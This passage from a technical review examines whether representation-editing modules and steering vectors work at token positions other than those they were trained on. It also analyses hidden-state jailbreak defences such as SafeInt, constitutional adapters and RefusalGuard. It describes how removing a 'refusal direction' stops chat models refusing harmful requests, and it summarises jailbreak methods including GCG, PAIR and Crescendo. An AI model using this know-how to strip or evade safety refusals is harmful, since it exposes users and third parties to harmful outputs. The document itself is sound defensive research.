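On four maths datasets, LoReFT averaged 42.6% with LLaMA-7B, while LoRA averaged 46.9%. *ReFT* gives two possible reasons for LoReFT's weaker results. In maths, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and as a reply grows, the edited prompt becomes a smaller part of the text that each new token can attend to, so the edit's effect might fade. The maths tasks were also harder. But LoReFT did better than LoRA at following instructions, with replies of up to 2,048 tokens, so long replies don't always put it at a disadvantage.

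Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tested the idea directly by training rank-16 adapters on long-form writing with Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. They then used 120 prompts requesting texts of specified lengths, from a few hundred words to tens of thousands. They scored each output on its quality and, separately, on how closely it matched the requested length.

Prompt-only LoRA did as well as all-position LoRA on both scores at every length, so its effect didn't fade. Prompt-only DiReFT failed by writing far too much, rather than by returning to the base model's behaviour. Most of its responses to requests for 2,000 words or more ran to the 32,768-token limit. All-position DiReFT followed the requested lengths better than the base model did and kept its quality.

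The prompt-only DiReFT edit therefore still had a strong effect thousands of tokens later, but the effect no longer depended properly on the length requested in the prompt.

Two follow-up experiments ruled out simple explanations:

- LoRA normally changes the matrices that produce keys and values, so it can directly alter what later tokens read from the prompt. DiReFT changes them only indirectly, through the hidden state. But LoRA still worked when the researchers restricted it to the MLP blocks, where it has no direct access to keys and values either.
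- DiReFT at rank 16 trains fewer parameters than LoRA at the same rank. Raising its rank to 128 didn't help. It still wrote at least 7,000 words whatever length the prompt requested, and it hit the limit on more than 70% of the requests for 2,000 words or more.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues conjecture that the cause is structural. They suggest that LoRA changes how the model encodes the prompt and that this change persists through the reply, while DiReFT adds a fixed signal that can't support behaviour that depends on the request.

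This account doesn't quite fit DiReFT's formula, because the edit contains Ah and so varies with the hidden state. LoRA's addition to each matrix's output is also a low-rank linear function of the matrix's input. A more relevant difference might be that LoRA acts inside the MLP and attention blocks, before their nonlinear steps, while DiReFT acts on the hidden state after the layer has finished. The experiments don't test this, and they don't include LoReFT, the type of module He and colleagues use, which might behave differently.

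### Choosing positions for each input

Editing only fixed positions at the ends of a prompt may miss the tokens that matter most. In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) let the positions vary with the input. Their method, CRFT, uses scores to select hidden states in each layer and edits them with the LoReFT formula.

It uses two kinds of rule to select tokens. One selects tokens that attend mainly to themselves, because they are assumed to have already gathered important information. The other selects tokens that receive a lot of attention from others, because an edit there can affect many other tokens. Both can also use saliency scores, which combine attention with its gradient to estimate how much each attention link between tokens affects the answer.

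On GSM8K with LLaMA-2-7B, ReFT applied to the first seven and last seven tokens of the input scored 29.0%. Twelve versions of CRFT, which chooses positions for each input, scored between 29.6% and 32.8%, a gain of 0.6 to 3.8 points. The model without fine-tuning scored 14.6%, and LoRA scored up to 38.5%.

Results on other tasks depended heavily on the rule for selecting tokens. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Huang and colleagues tested two versions of the rule based on attention from other tokens. The version that could select only among tokens already chosen in the layer below scored 50.6%, while the version without that restriction scored 66.4%. Fixed positions scored 58.6%.

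The number of edited tokens may also explain some of the gain. When Huang and colleagues lowered the selection threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, which makes the method edit more tokens, one version's score on GSM8K rose from 29.6% to 33.2%. None of the twelve versions in the main comparison scored that high.

CRFT might edit token 12 of one problem and token 85 of the next, but the same rule selects the tokens in training and in use. The module therefore edits the same kind of hidden state it was trained on, so this does not count as transfer to a new kind of position.

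An attention-based rule might help a defence by placing the module on the adversarial tokens, because the GCG suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied worked by drawing attention. But an attacker who knew the rule could look for tokens that harm the answer without triggering the rule. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on reasoning tasks, not resistance to attack.

### The missing transfer experiment

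A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trains a ReFT module at one set of positions and applies it unchanged at another. The closest is a small experiment in *PreFT*, which trained a new prompt-only LoRA to imitate the outputs of an all-position adapter.

The new prompt-only adapters had little success imitating the all-position adapter. On the base version of a 1B Llama model, they scored between 6.1% and 9.4% on an instruction-following test, compared with 21.6% for the all-position adapter and 16.5% for the untrained model. However, accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 13.3% to between 25.7% and 28.2%. Even a clear success would have shown only that a new module can learn similar behaviour at fewer positions.

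Testing transfer directly would take little extra work, because the software that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues released can run an adapter on either the prompt alone or every token. A researcher could take an adapter trained only on the prompt and run it, unchanged, on every token, including reply tokens whose hidden states it did not modify during training. If accuracy did not fall, the adapter would have transferred to those positions, at least for ordinary tasks.

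## Steering vectors taken from one token and applied at others

Research on activation steering comes closer to the missing transfer experiment than work on ReFT does. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's hidden states, or remove from them, to make some behaviour more or less likely. They often compute the vector at one token, such as the last token of the prompt, and then apply it at many others. However, the edit is much simpler than a ReFT module's, and most experiments change the number of edited tokens along with their positions.

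### Why a fixed direction moves more easily

The usual way to find a steering vector is the difference in means. The researcher averages the hidden states at one layer and token over texts that show a behaviour, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts the second average from the first. Let r̂ be the result, scaled to length 1. The two common edits are:

- Addition: Φ(h) = h + λr̂
- Removal: Φ(h) = h − (r̂ᵀh)r̂

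Here λ is a strength the researcher chooses, and r̂ᵀh is the coordinate of h along r̂. Removal sets this coordinate to zero. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, treat removal as an addition whose strength depends on the hidden state.

Both edits are special cases of LoReFT at rank 1, with r̂ᵀ as R. Setting W = R and b = λ gives addition, while setting W and b to zero gives removal. A trained module can use any W and b, so its edit can depend on the whole hidden state. Suppose r̂ is (1, 0, 0), and compare three edits at two tokens:

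| Edit | Change to coordinate 1 at the last token, (2, 3, 1) | Change to coordinate 1 at an earlier token, (−1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add r̂ with strength 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Remove r̂ | −2 | +1 |
| LoReFT rule: set coordinate 1 to the third number plus 1 | 0 | +6 |

The LoReFT rule fits the last token exactly and leaves its clean state unchanged, but it makes a larger change than any other rule at the earlier token. Addition makes the same change everywhere, so its clean misfit, in the terms used for Proposition 1, is λ at every position, whatever the average hidden state there. Removal depends only on the coordinate along r̂ and cannot increase the hidden state's norm. An unfamiliar hidden state therefore has fewer ways to cause an extreme edit under addition or removal than under LoReFT.

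Adding the same steering vector can have different effects at different tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, a vector of length 10 is 24% of the length of a typical mid-sequence hidden state but less than 2% of the length of the start token's. After normalisation, it therefore hardly affects the start token. The vector's direction may also affect what later layers compute at only some tokens.

A steering vector's simplicity also limits its use as a defence. If an attack moves a hidden state from h to h + Δ, adding λr̂ shifts both states equally, so they remain Δ apart. The addition can make a chat model more likely to refuse, but it does so on harmless requests too. Removing the r̂ direction deletes only the part of Δ that lies along it. That is one direction out of thousands, and He et al. found no measurable protection against GCG from a trained module that could edit four directions. A steering vector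 that works well at other positions is therefore weak evidence that a module trained to repair attacks will do so.

### The refusal direction

The strongest evidence that a direction taken from one token can work at others comes from the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues studied in 13 open chat models in 2024. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and took the difference between the two sets' mean hidden states at every layer, for each template token that follows the instruction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has five such tokens and 32 layers, which gave 160 candidate directions.

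They chose one candidate per model on a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions:

1. They removed the candidate while the model processed harmful instructions, and measured how likely the reply was to begin with a refusal.
2. They added the candidate on harmless instructions, and discarded it if this didn't make the model inclined to refuse.
3. They removed the candidate on harmless instructions, and discarded it if the next-token probabilities changed much (a KL divergence of 0.1 or more). They also excluded the last fifth of the layers.
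4. Of the remaining candidates, they kept the one whose removal lowered refusal most in step 1.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen direction came from layer 12, at the marker that closes the user's turn. In most of the other models, it came from the last token of the prompt.

Arditi and colleagues then removed the direction at every layer and every token, including generated tokens. Most of the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction at every token in a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests.

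They also built the removal into the weights, so that the model could no longer write the direction into the residual stream. This is mathematically the same edit, and it applies at every position. On harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, it gave an attack success rate of 79.9% for Llama-2-7B without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one. Scores on three general benchmarks changed little for most models, although accuracy on TruthfulQA fell.

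These experiments do apply a vector at positions other than the one it was computed from. Transfer requires that the edit do little harm at the new positions and that it have a useful effect there. The benchmark scores suggest that removing the direction does little harm to ordinary text, but the evidence for a useful effect is weaker. The edited tokens always included the source token, so the edit at that token could account for much of the effect. This is plausible because the model begins its reply from the template tokens. Removing the direction everywhere except at the template tokens would show how much the edits at other positions contribute.

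The selection procedure also favours transfer. Arditi and colleagues scored each candidate by applying it at every token, so they would probably have rejected a direction that worked at its source but did damage elsewhere. Training a last-token ReFT module includes no such check, because the loss depends only on the effect of editing T. A developer could add a similar check by training several last-token modules and keeping the one that does best at earlier tokens, but the choice of module would then depend on performance at those tokens.

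The attack success rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, and researchers have since trained chat models to keep refusing when someone removes the direction. Later steering experiments show that an edit at one token can have much of the effect of edits at many, so an attack's success with edits at every token is poor evidence that each edit helped.

### The number of tokens and the choice of token

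Moving a vector from one token to many also raises the dose, meaning the combined effect of the edit's strength and the number of tokens that receive it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, took their vectors from the last prompt token and applied them to four sets of tokens. For each set, they looked for the smallest strength at which most cases began to produce corrupted output, and used it as the maximum:

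| Tokens that receive the vector | Maximum factor, Gemma-2B-IT | Maximum factor, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

On Gemma, the largest tolerable steering factor was ten times higher for the last prompt token alone than for the whole prompt. The number of edited tokens isn't the only influence on this maximum, since it was the same for steering every token of a reply, up to 32, as for steering one prompt token. One possible reason is that edits to the prompt affect the whole reply from its first token, while edits to the output build up as the reply grows.

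These factors measure only the strength of the vector. A vector could corrupt the output at a given strength even if it did not carry the intended concept at the new tokens. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues added the vector to all prompt tokens, and the target concept appeared in the replies. This reuses the vector at other tokens, but the edited tokens again included the source token, as they did for the refusal direction.

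The same vector can also work well on one text and badly on another when applied at the same positions. For each test question, Gao and colleagues computed how an instruction to express the concept would change the hidden states. Questions with similar changes didn't tend to need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.034). If a vector fails at a new position, the cause may therefore be the text. A fair transfer test would also steer the same texts at the old position as a control.

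The choice of token can matter even when only one token is edited. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, studied models that write multiple-choice questions and place the correct answer under some letters too often. For 200 questions in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had made A the correct answer, they tried to shift the correct answer to B by steering one token of the question.

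Steering the second-to-last token shifted the answer in just over 22% of cases at best, compared with 16–17% for the last token. At high strengths, random vectors of the same length shifted it in 8–10% of cases. With 200 questions, the gap between the two tokens is about 6 points (95% interval roughly −2 to 13, treating the runs as independent), and both figures are the best of many layers. The pattern across layers is more convincing evidence of a difference, since steering the second-to-last token had a stronger and more stable effect.

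Tang and colleagues suggest that the last token gives a less informative vector because it is usually a question mark, whose hidden states vary little. Yet when they trained small classifiers to predict the answer's letter from hidden states within the question, the last token tended to give the best predictions in most models. The token where information is easiest to detect may therefore be a poor place to change it. Developers often choose the last token for the information gathered there, so this is a reason for caution about last-token modules.

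Tang and colleagues computed a separate vector for each token and applied it at that same token, so their experiment tests downstream influence, not whether a vector works at another position. Applying the second-to-last token's vector at the question mark, and vice versa, would have tested that with the same amount of steering.

### One steered token in place of many

Zhu and Zhu worked out when a strong edit at one token can replace weaker edits at several. Consider one attention head at a later token, which gives position i an attention weight αᵢ. Adding λr̂ at every position in a set S changes each value vector by λW_V r̂. If the attention weights stay fixed, the head's output moves by

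λ (Σ αᵢ) W_V r̂, with the sum over S

Adding βr̂ only at position j, one of the positions in S, moves the output by βα_j W_V r̂. The two edits match exactly when

β = λ (Σ αᵢ) / α_j

If S has four tokens with weights of 0.1 each and λ is 1, then β is 4, and both edits move the output by 0.4 W_V r̂. When the weights differ, the required strength depends on which token is steered. In Zhu and Zhu's example, two tokens have weights of 1/4 and 3/4, and steering the first alone requires a strength of 4λ. By the same formula, steering the second alone requires 4λ/3.

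In practice, the edits also change keys, and therefore attention weights. Let g be the change in a token's attention score when r̂ is added to it once, and let D be the largest distance between any two of the original value vectors. The two outputs then differ by at most

(|g|/4) [ D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²) ‖W_V r̂‖ ]

The proof compares each edit's output with the output it would give if the attention weights stayed fixed. An edit of strength γ multiplies the unnormalised weight of every edited token by e^(γg). The edited tokens' share of attention is a logistic function of γg, whose slope is at most 1/4, so the share changes by at most |γg|/4. This shifts attention between the edited tokens and the rest, and the average values of the two groups differ by at most D + |γ|‖W_V r̂‖. Multiplying these two limits for λ and for β, then adding the two products, gives the bound.

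In the four-token example, suppose g is 0.05, D is 2 and W_V r̂ has length 1. The bound is then 0.34, almost as large as the intended movement of 0.4. The actual gap can be much smaller. If the four tokens have a value of 1 and all others have −1, the two outputs differ by about 0.07. The β² term makes the bound much weaker as the block grows, since replacing edits at 128 equally weighted tokens would require β = 128λ.

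A later token has many heads, and each may need a different β. Suppose a second head gave weights of 3/4 and 1/4 to the two tokens in the earlier example. Steering only the first token would then require a strength of 4λ/3 for this head and 4λ for the original one, so no single strength could match both. The result also assumes that the context's hidden states are fixed before the edit, whereas steering in a real model changes later hidden states and the generated text.

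The calculation covers downstream influence and dose. It does not show whether r̂ expresses the same behaviour at every token, because W_V turns r̂ into the same change in value wherever it is added.

The formula extends to ReFT modules, whose edits eᵢ differ between tokens. With fixed attention weights, a single edit of (Σ αᵢeᵢ)/α_j at position j would have the same effect on one attention head as all the separate edits, and it would lie in the same edited subspace. But the module at j receives only that token's hidden state, from which it would have to predict every other token's edit. A steering vector avoids this difficulty because every token gets the same edit. The difficulty remains for a last-token defence against GCG, which may be one reason a suffix window does better.

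Zhu and Zhu tested the formula in OLMo 3 7B on 100 harmful requests, comparing steering at 128 positions with steering at one. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted β gave the smallest average difference in attention output.

They then tested behaviour in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, replying positively, replying politely, and presenting the final answer to a maths problem in either of two formats. All the vectors came from the final prompt token. Steering started at that token and lasted for one position, for five, or through the whole reply.

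A short span, often a single token, retained much of the behavioural effect of full steering and preserved more accuracy on general or maths questions. On OLMo 3 7B, longer spans gave modest extra control over refusal but reduced accuracy more. In some settings, full steering gave stronger control than short spans. The comparison is coarse because the strengths for addition came from only four values, each ten times the one before.

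When only one position is steered, the vector is applied at the token it was taken from, so it affects the reply only through its influence on later tokens. Full steering reuses the vector at every generated token. The loss of accuracy could occur because the vector fits those tokens badly or because the total steering is too strong. Steering only the generated tokens, at a strength that matches the effect of the single-position edit, would help to separate these explanations.

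On the maths tasks, the brief edit still affected the format of the final answer after the model had written out its reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect lasts. The edit might alter an internal state that persists, or change the first few words, which then guide the rest. In one example, steering only the final prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and carry on with a refusal. A classifier writes no reply, so the second mechanism can't apply to it, and a single edit that works in a chat model might do less for a film-review classifier. The refusal test did not include an attacker who searched for suffixes to defeat the steering.

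### Strengths that depend on the hidden state

Steering every generated token treats them all as needing the edit equally. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Right Token, Right Time* by comparing methods that differ only in which generated tokens they steer. The direction, layer, strength and target share of steered tokens were the same for every method. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B less toxic, more fearful or sadder.

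One method steers the tokens whose hidden states are least aligned with the target behaviour. A second also tracks alignment over recent tokens and steers more often when the text keeps drifting from the target. When the fewest tokens were steered, these methods changed behaviour two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random did. On the emotion tasks, the second method had 89–92% of the effect of full steering while editing about half of the tokens.

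Choosing tokens by need also did less damage to the text. On ordinary instructions, with Gemma steered away from toxicity, perplexity (lower is more fluent) changed as follows:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| Half, chosen by current and recent alignment | 23.9 |
| Half, chosen at random | 30.2 |
| All | 41.2 |

The dose was nearly equal, so the study shows that the choice of tokens itself matters. It doesn't test whether a vector from one token works at another. Eshraghi and colleagues built the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into separate features, and averaged those features over all the tokens of many texts. The direction therefore has no single source position, which might help it work at many positions.

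In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction changes a model's hidden states at each token of its reply. They ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction in the prompt, and subtracted the hidden states token by token. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly changed the hidden states of some reply tokens and barely affected others. Adding the same vector at every token reproduces this pattern poorly.

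They therefore trained an edit with a fixed direction z but a variable strength:

Φ(h) = h + λ(h)z, where λ(h) = max(0, wᵀh + b)

The user can also multiply the whole edit by an overall strength. Training sets w, b and z. Without the cut-off at zero, this would be a rank-1 DiReFT module, so it lies between a steering vector and a full ReFT module. Heyman and Vandeputte compared it with a fixed-strength edit trained in the same way, on three personality traits. The scores show how strongly replies expressed the trait when both methods were set to the same level of coherence:

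| Model | Fixed, one layer | Variable, one layer | Fixed, all layers | Variable, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

Letting the edit's strength depend on the hidden state added about 10 to 12 points when only one layer was edited, but made almost no difference when every layer was edited. The single-layer gain was much larger on instructions about format. Four models followed 55–66% of these instructions with the variable-strength edit, against 11–19% with the fixed-strength one, though neither edit's overall strength was tuned for this test.

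He and colleagues' defence also acts in only one layer, and these results suggest that making the edit depend on the hidden state helps most in that case. But this dependence also makes reuse riskier, because at an unfamiliar token wᵀh + b could be large when no edit is needed, or negative when one is. Heyman and Vandeputte trained w and b over all the tokens where they later used the edit, so they did not test reuse at other tokens or the effect of moving the module.

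They found that later layers can reduce the error from a badly placed edit. At the steered layer, the single-layer methods produced hidden states further from the prompted model's than no steering did. Some layers later, the steered states were closer than the unsteered ones. A reused module's errors at earlier tokens might likewise shrink before they reach the output, so the reconstruction error measured at the module could overstate the harm.

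## Jailbreak tests of hidden-state defences in chat models

Chat models already refuse most plainly harmful requests, and a jailbreak succeeds by getting past that refusal. If a hidden-state defence can detect a jailbreak, it only has to trigger a refusal, because refusing is the right response to every jailbreak. This is easier than defending a film-review classifier, where the defence has to restore the clean state or work out which label is right. He and colleagues didn't test LAT-ReFT on models that generate text, but other researchers have trained hidden-state edits for such models, and one of these edits acts at the last token.

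### How SafeInt detects a jailbreak

In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the *ReFT* team) first checked whether jailbreaks are recognisable from hidden states. They collected 128 jailbreak prompts made with GCG, 128 plain harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They then trained a simple classifier at every layer of four chat models to sort the prompts into these three groups. On new prompts of the same kinds, accuracy stayed above 95% from the tenth or eleventh layer onwards.

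Wu and colleagues also tested the same classifiers on jailbreaks from AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak text, and DeepInception, which hides the request inside layers of fiction. Accuracy was above 90% in most layers of three models, but in Vicuna-7B mainly in the middle layers. They conclude that different jailbreak methods produce similar hidden states.

The evidence for this is weaker than 90% accuracy would normally provide. Only 100 of the 450 test prompts came from the new methods, so a classifier could reach 90% accuracy overall while getting 45 of those 100 wrong. All the jailbreaks also started from requests in one dataset, AdvBench, while the plain harmful requests came from other datasets, so the classifiers may have learned partly to recognise the dataset.

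### Training the edit at the last token

SafeInt uses the LoReFT formula on the last token's hidden state at layer 12. The goal is to make a jailbreak's hidden state look like that of a plain harmful request, which the model would refuse. Training combines three losses:

1. **Classification.** In chosen layers above the edit, a classifier estimates the probability that a state belongs to a plain harmful request. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, for jailbreaks and for plain harmful requests. If an edited jailbreak gets a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At 0.9 it is 0.11.
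2. **Contrast.** A second loss pulls edited jailbreak states towards those of plain harmful requests, and pushes them away from harmless states and from their own unedited versions.
3. **Reconstruction.** A third loss penalises any change to the states of harmless and plain harmful prompts.

Wu and colleagues needed to apply the first two losses only at the last layer for Llama 2, but applied them from layer 15 through the last layer for Vicuna, which refuses less reliably.

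The reconstruction loss matters for reuse at other tokens. In the edited layer, the change it penalises has the same length as the clean misfit, so SafeInt trains the module to keep its misfit small on last tokens, but nothing in the training constrains the module at earlier tokens. When Wu and colleagues dropped this loss, Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality marked out of 10, fell from 5.09 to 4.09. A module without this constraint can therefore noticeably lower answer quality even when used at the position it was trained on.

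The 128 GCG prompts stay the same throughout training, and there is no inner search for new attacks as the module improves, so the training isn't adversarial in the sense used for LAT.

### Results against six attacks

Wu and colleagues tested the defence on 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from JailbreakBench, a second set of harmful requests. Besides GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception, they used PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes and refines the jailbreak, and a simple attack that translates the request into one of six other languages. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was harmful. The table gives attack success rates before and after adding the module:

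| Attack | Vicuna, AdvBench | Vicuna, JailbreakBench | Llama 2, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% → 0% | 74% → 0% | 30% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 82% → 2% | 76% → 4% | 34% → 0% |
| DeepInception | 64% → 0% | 54% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| PAIR | 54% → 2% | 42% → 2% | 2% → 0% |
| TAP | 84% → 8% | 66% → 4% | 10% → 0% |
| Translation | 30% → 4% | 30% → 8% | 0% → 0% |

Only GCG jailbreaks appeared in training, so the other five rows test generalisation to new methods. The reductions on Vicuna are far larger than sampling error would explain. The Llama 2 results provide much less evidence, because four of the attacks rarely worked on it even without the defence. With 50 requests, a result of 0% is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%.

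SafeInt's lead over other defences is narrower than the paper implies by claiming to outperform them all. On Vicuna and AdvBench, SafeDecoding, which changes the model's output probabilities with the help of a second model, held TAP to a 12% success rate and PAIR to 4%. These results differ from SafeInt's by two requests and one request out of 50. SafeInt preserved quality better, scoring 5.09 on MT-Bench against 4.84 for SafeDecoding and 5.21 for undefended Vicuna. Llama 2 scored 5.82 with SafeInt and 5.80 without it. A second benchmark, Just-Eval, showed similarly small losses in quality. But neither benchmark concentrates on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a jailbreak detector is most likely to refuse by mistake.

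Wu and colleagues also used GCG and AutoDAN to optimise prompts against Vicuna with the module in place, which is a stronger test than replaying old jailbreaks. GCG still succeeded on none of the requests, and AutoDAN succeeded on 0% of AdvBench and 6% of JailbreakBench. However, the prompts were optimised to produce a harmful answer, and an attacker who knew the design could also search for prompts whose last-token state the module would not classify as a jailbreak.

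These results are much better than those He and colleagues got from a last-token module, which still let GCG flip the classification of 61% of film reviews. The difference in tasks could explain much of the gap. A defence can use a suspicious suffix as a sign that a chat model should refuse, but the suffix gives no information about whether a review is positive. SafeInt was also trained on real GCG prompts, in which the attack has already affected the last token, whereas the last-token version of LAT-ReFT was trained against perturbations of that token alone.

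SafeInt also does not have to remove the attack's influence, much of which may reach the last token only in higher layers, as in Ben-Tov and colleagues' example. An edit at layer 12 can still push the state towards refusal strongly enough to outweigh that influence in later layers, and SafeInt's losses in those layers train it to do so.

The choice of layer affected the results, as it did for LAT-ReFT. When the edit was tried at different layers of Vicuna, from 10 to 20, attacks generally succeeded less often with the edit at the middle layers than at the later ones, and layer 13 worked best. Wu and colleagues did not test the edit at other token positions.

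They also leave open whether the module acts only at the end of the prompt or also on each new token of the reply. If it acts only once, its effect on the whole reply comes from that single edit. If it acts on every new token, it runs at positions where it was never trained, because the training prompts had no replies. The nearly unchanged MT-Bench scores would then be evidence that using it at those positions does little harm. A one-line description of the software settings would be enough to tell which is the case.

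### Constitutional adapters and edits at every token

By contrast, the edits in *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) act on every token, and the training data contain no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja first tried training on successful jailbreaks and on harmful requests that the model had refused, but the results generalised poorly to unseen jailbreaks. SafeInt's success with GCG prompts alone may therefore not carry over to other designs.

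Instead, they had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations illustrating the constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. They trained two kinds of adapter to predict this text, a LoRA and the ReLU steer, which applies Heyman and Vandeputte's variable-strength edit in every layer.

Training on any synthetic text also changes the model's style, so they trained a second adapter on a control corpus, based on a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. The constitutional adapter is the difference between the two. For the ReLU steer, this is

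Φ(h) = h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

where f_C and f_K are the edits learned from the constitution and the control text, and α is a strength that the developer can change at any time. If f_C would add (3, 1, 0) to a hidden state and f_K would add (1, 1, 0), the adapter with α = 1 adds (2, 0, 0).

The main tests used Qwen3.5-4B and three training runs per adapter. The comparison in the table is with a fixed refusal direction, which Lowet and Kurzeja also added at every token:

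| Attack | Success without defence | Reduction in points, fixed refusal direction | Reduction in points, ReLU steer (lowest to highest run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing in the past tense | 35% | 22 | 16 to 29 |
| "Pliny" jailbreak templates | 56% | 34 | 12 to 51 |
| Best of 75 random variations | 76% | 52 | 28 to 69 |
| Crescendo (gradual escalation over several turns) | 99% | 8 | 4 to 28 |
| ActorAttack (approach through related people and topics) | 95% | 7 | 28 to 53 |

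Both methods edit every token, so the adapter's advantage on ActorAttack can't come from which positions it edits. It must come from what the edit does or from the number of layers edited, since the refusal direction acts in only one layer. Crescendo still succeeded against the defence about 84% of the time, averaged over the three runs.

Results vary widely between runs. The three ReLU steers rank in the same order on seven of the paper's eight attacks and in how often they refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming wording, refusals rose by 11, 20 and 32 percentage points from 5%. Part of the protection may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

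The ReLU steer also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks, on average by 13 points on tool calling, 8 on programming, 5 on maths and 3 on general knowledge. The LoRA version lowered programming accuracy more, by 21 points. In three other model families, the effects were somewhat smaller and more variable. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test an attacker who optimises against the adapter itself.

The control adapters unexpectedly made Qwen easier to jailbreak, although their training text was harmless. The ReLU versions raised the success rate of the Pliny templates by 37 to 39 points. Reversing the sign of the control edits also weakened the defence. An edit that doesn't suit a model's safety behaviour can therefore damage refusals that worked before, which is a risk for any module that a developer copies to unfamiliar tokens.

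### A test at unfamiliar position numbers

In one experiment, Lowet and Kurzeja ran a hidden-state defence at positions outside its training range, though they designed the experiment to test whether a safety instruction at the start of a prompt loses its effect when a long text separates it from the jailbreak. They inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses. As the text grew, the instruction became less effective, and eventually the model did worse with it than without it. The refusal direction and the constitutional adapters remained robust at every length.

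All of the training documents fitted within 8,192 tokens, so 16,384 or more tokens of padding put the whole jailbreak and reply at position numbers that did not occur in training. The adapters still worked there, which is evidence that a trained edit can work at new position numbers. This agrees with the finding by Ruscio and colleagues that absolute position matters little after the first few tokens.

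This doesn't mean that a last-token module would work in the middle of a text. The adapters were trained on every token of thousands of documents, including ordinary mid-sentence tokens, while a last-token module is trained only on the ends of prompts. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the adapters were active on both the padding and the jailbreak. Switching them off for the padding, or for everything except the last token, would show which edits the defence needs.

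### RefusalGuard and later fine-tuning

A model can also lose its refusals when someone fine-tunes it, even on harmless data. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a LoReFT module for the fine-tuning itself and add a penalty that keeps it away from the directions involved in refusal. They extract these directions from the original model in each edited layer. If P is the projection onto them, the loss is

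task loss + λ × average of ‖P(Φ(h) − h)‖²

The module remains free to change the hidden state in all other directions.

In the harshest test of RefusalGuard, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. The model complied with 70.5% of AdvBench requests after ordinary LoRA training and 0.85% after RefusalGuard training. However, its accuracy on maths problems was lower with RefusalGuard, at 67% compared with 76%. When the fine-tuning data were harmless maths problems, the model complied with 36% of requests after LoRA and 3.5% after RefusalGuard, and accuracy differed by less than two percentage points.

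With only the penalty weight λ changed, attack success fell from 41% at λ = 0 (plain ReFT) to 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5. These tests use fixed sets of prompts, with no attacker searching for a suffix that defeats the module, so they aren't comparable with the results for SafeInt or LAT-ReFT.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri define the edited positions only as a chosen set and don't vary them. Still, the algebra allows a partial answer about transfer. A LoReFT edit equals Rᵀc(h), where c(h) is the clean misfit, so the penalty measures ‖PRᵀc(h)‖². Training can make this small in two ways:

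- The rows of R can be perpendicular to the refusal directions. Then PRᵀ is zero, and the module can't move any hidden state along those directions, at any position in the text.
- R can overlap with the refusal directions while c(h) happens to be small along the overlap for the states seen in training. At other positions c(h) could be large, and the protection would fail.

The loss doesn't favour the first solution over the second. Multiplying P by Rᵀ for a trained module would show which solution it learned, without running the model. Even the first solution protects only the edited layer, because later layers could turn a change in other directions into a change in refusal.

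### The designs side by side

| Defence | Positions in training | Positions in use | Adversarial objective | Threats tested | Position ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT-ReFT | Last token, or a suffix window | Same as in training | Yes, worst-case changes to hidden states | GCG and random suffixes on classifiers | Window length and place of attack, but no reuse of a module at new positions |
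| SafeInt | Last token of the prompt | Last token; unclear for replies | No, a fixed set of GCG prompts | Six jailbreak methods, two of them also optimised against the defence | None |
| Constitutional adapters | Every token | Every token | No, and no harmful requests | Eight jailbreak methods | None |
| RefusalGuard | A chosen set | The same chosen set | No | Fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data | None |

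The chat-model tests cover many more attacks on hidden-state defences than He and colleagues tried, but they do not show at which token positions a trained module works.

### Why a new jailbreak method is not a new position

SafeInt can stop AutoDAN prompts after training on GCG prompts, but its module receives the hidden state at the end of the prompt in both cases. The result means that the two attacks affect that state in similar enough ways for the same R, W and b to handle both. Reusing the module at an earlier token would require the hidden states there to be similar enough to those at the end of a prompt, which this result doesn't test.

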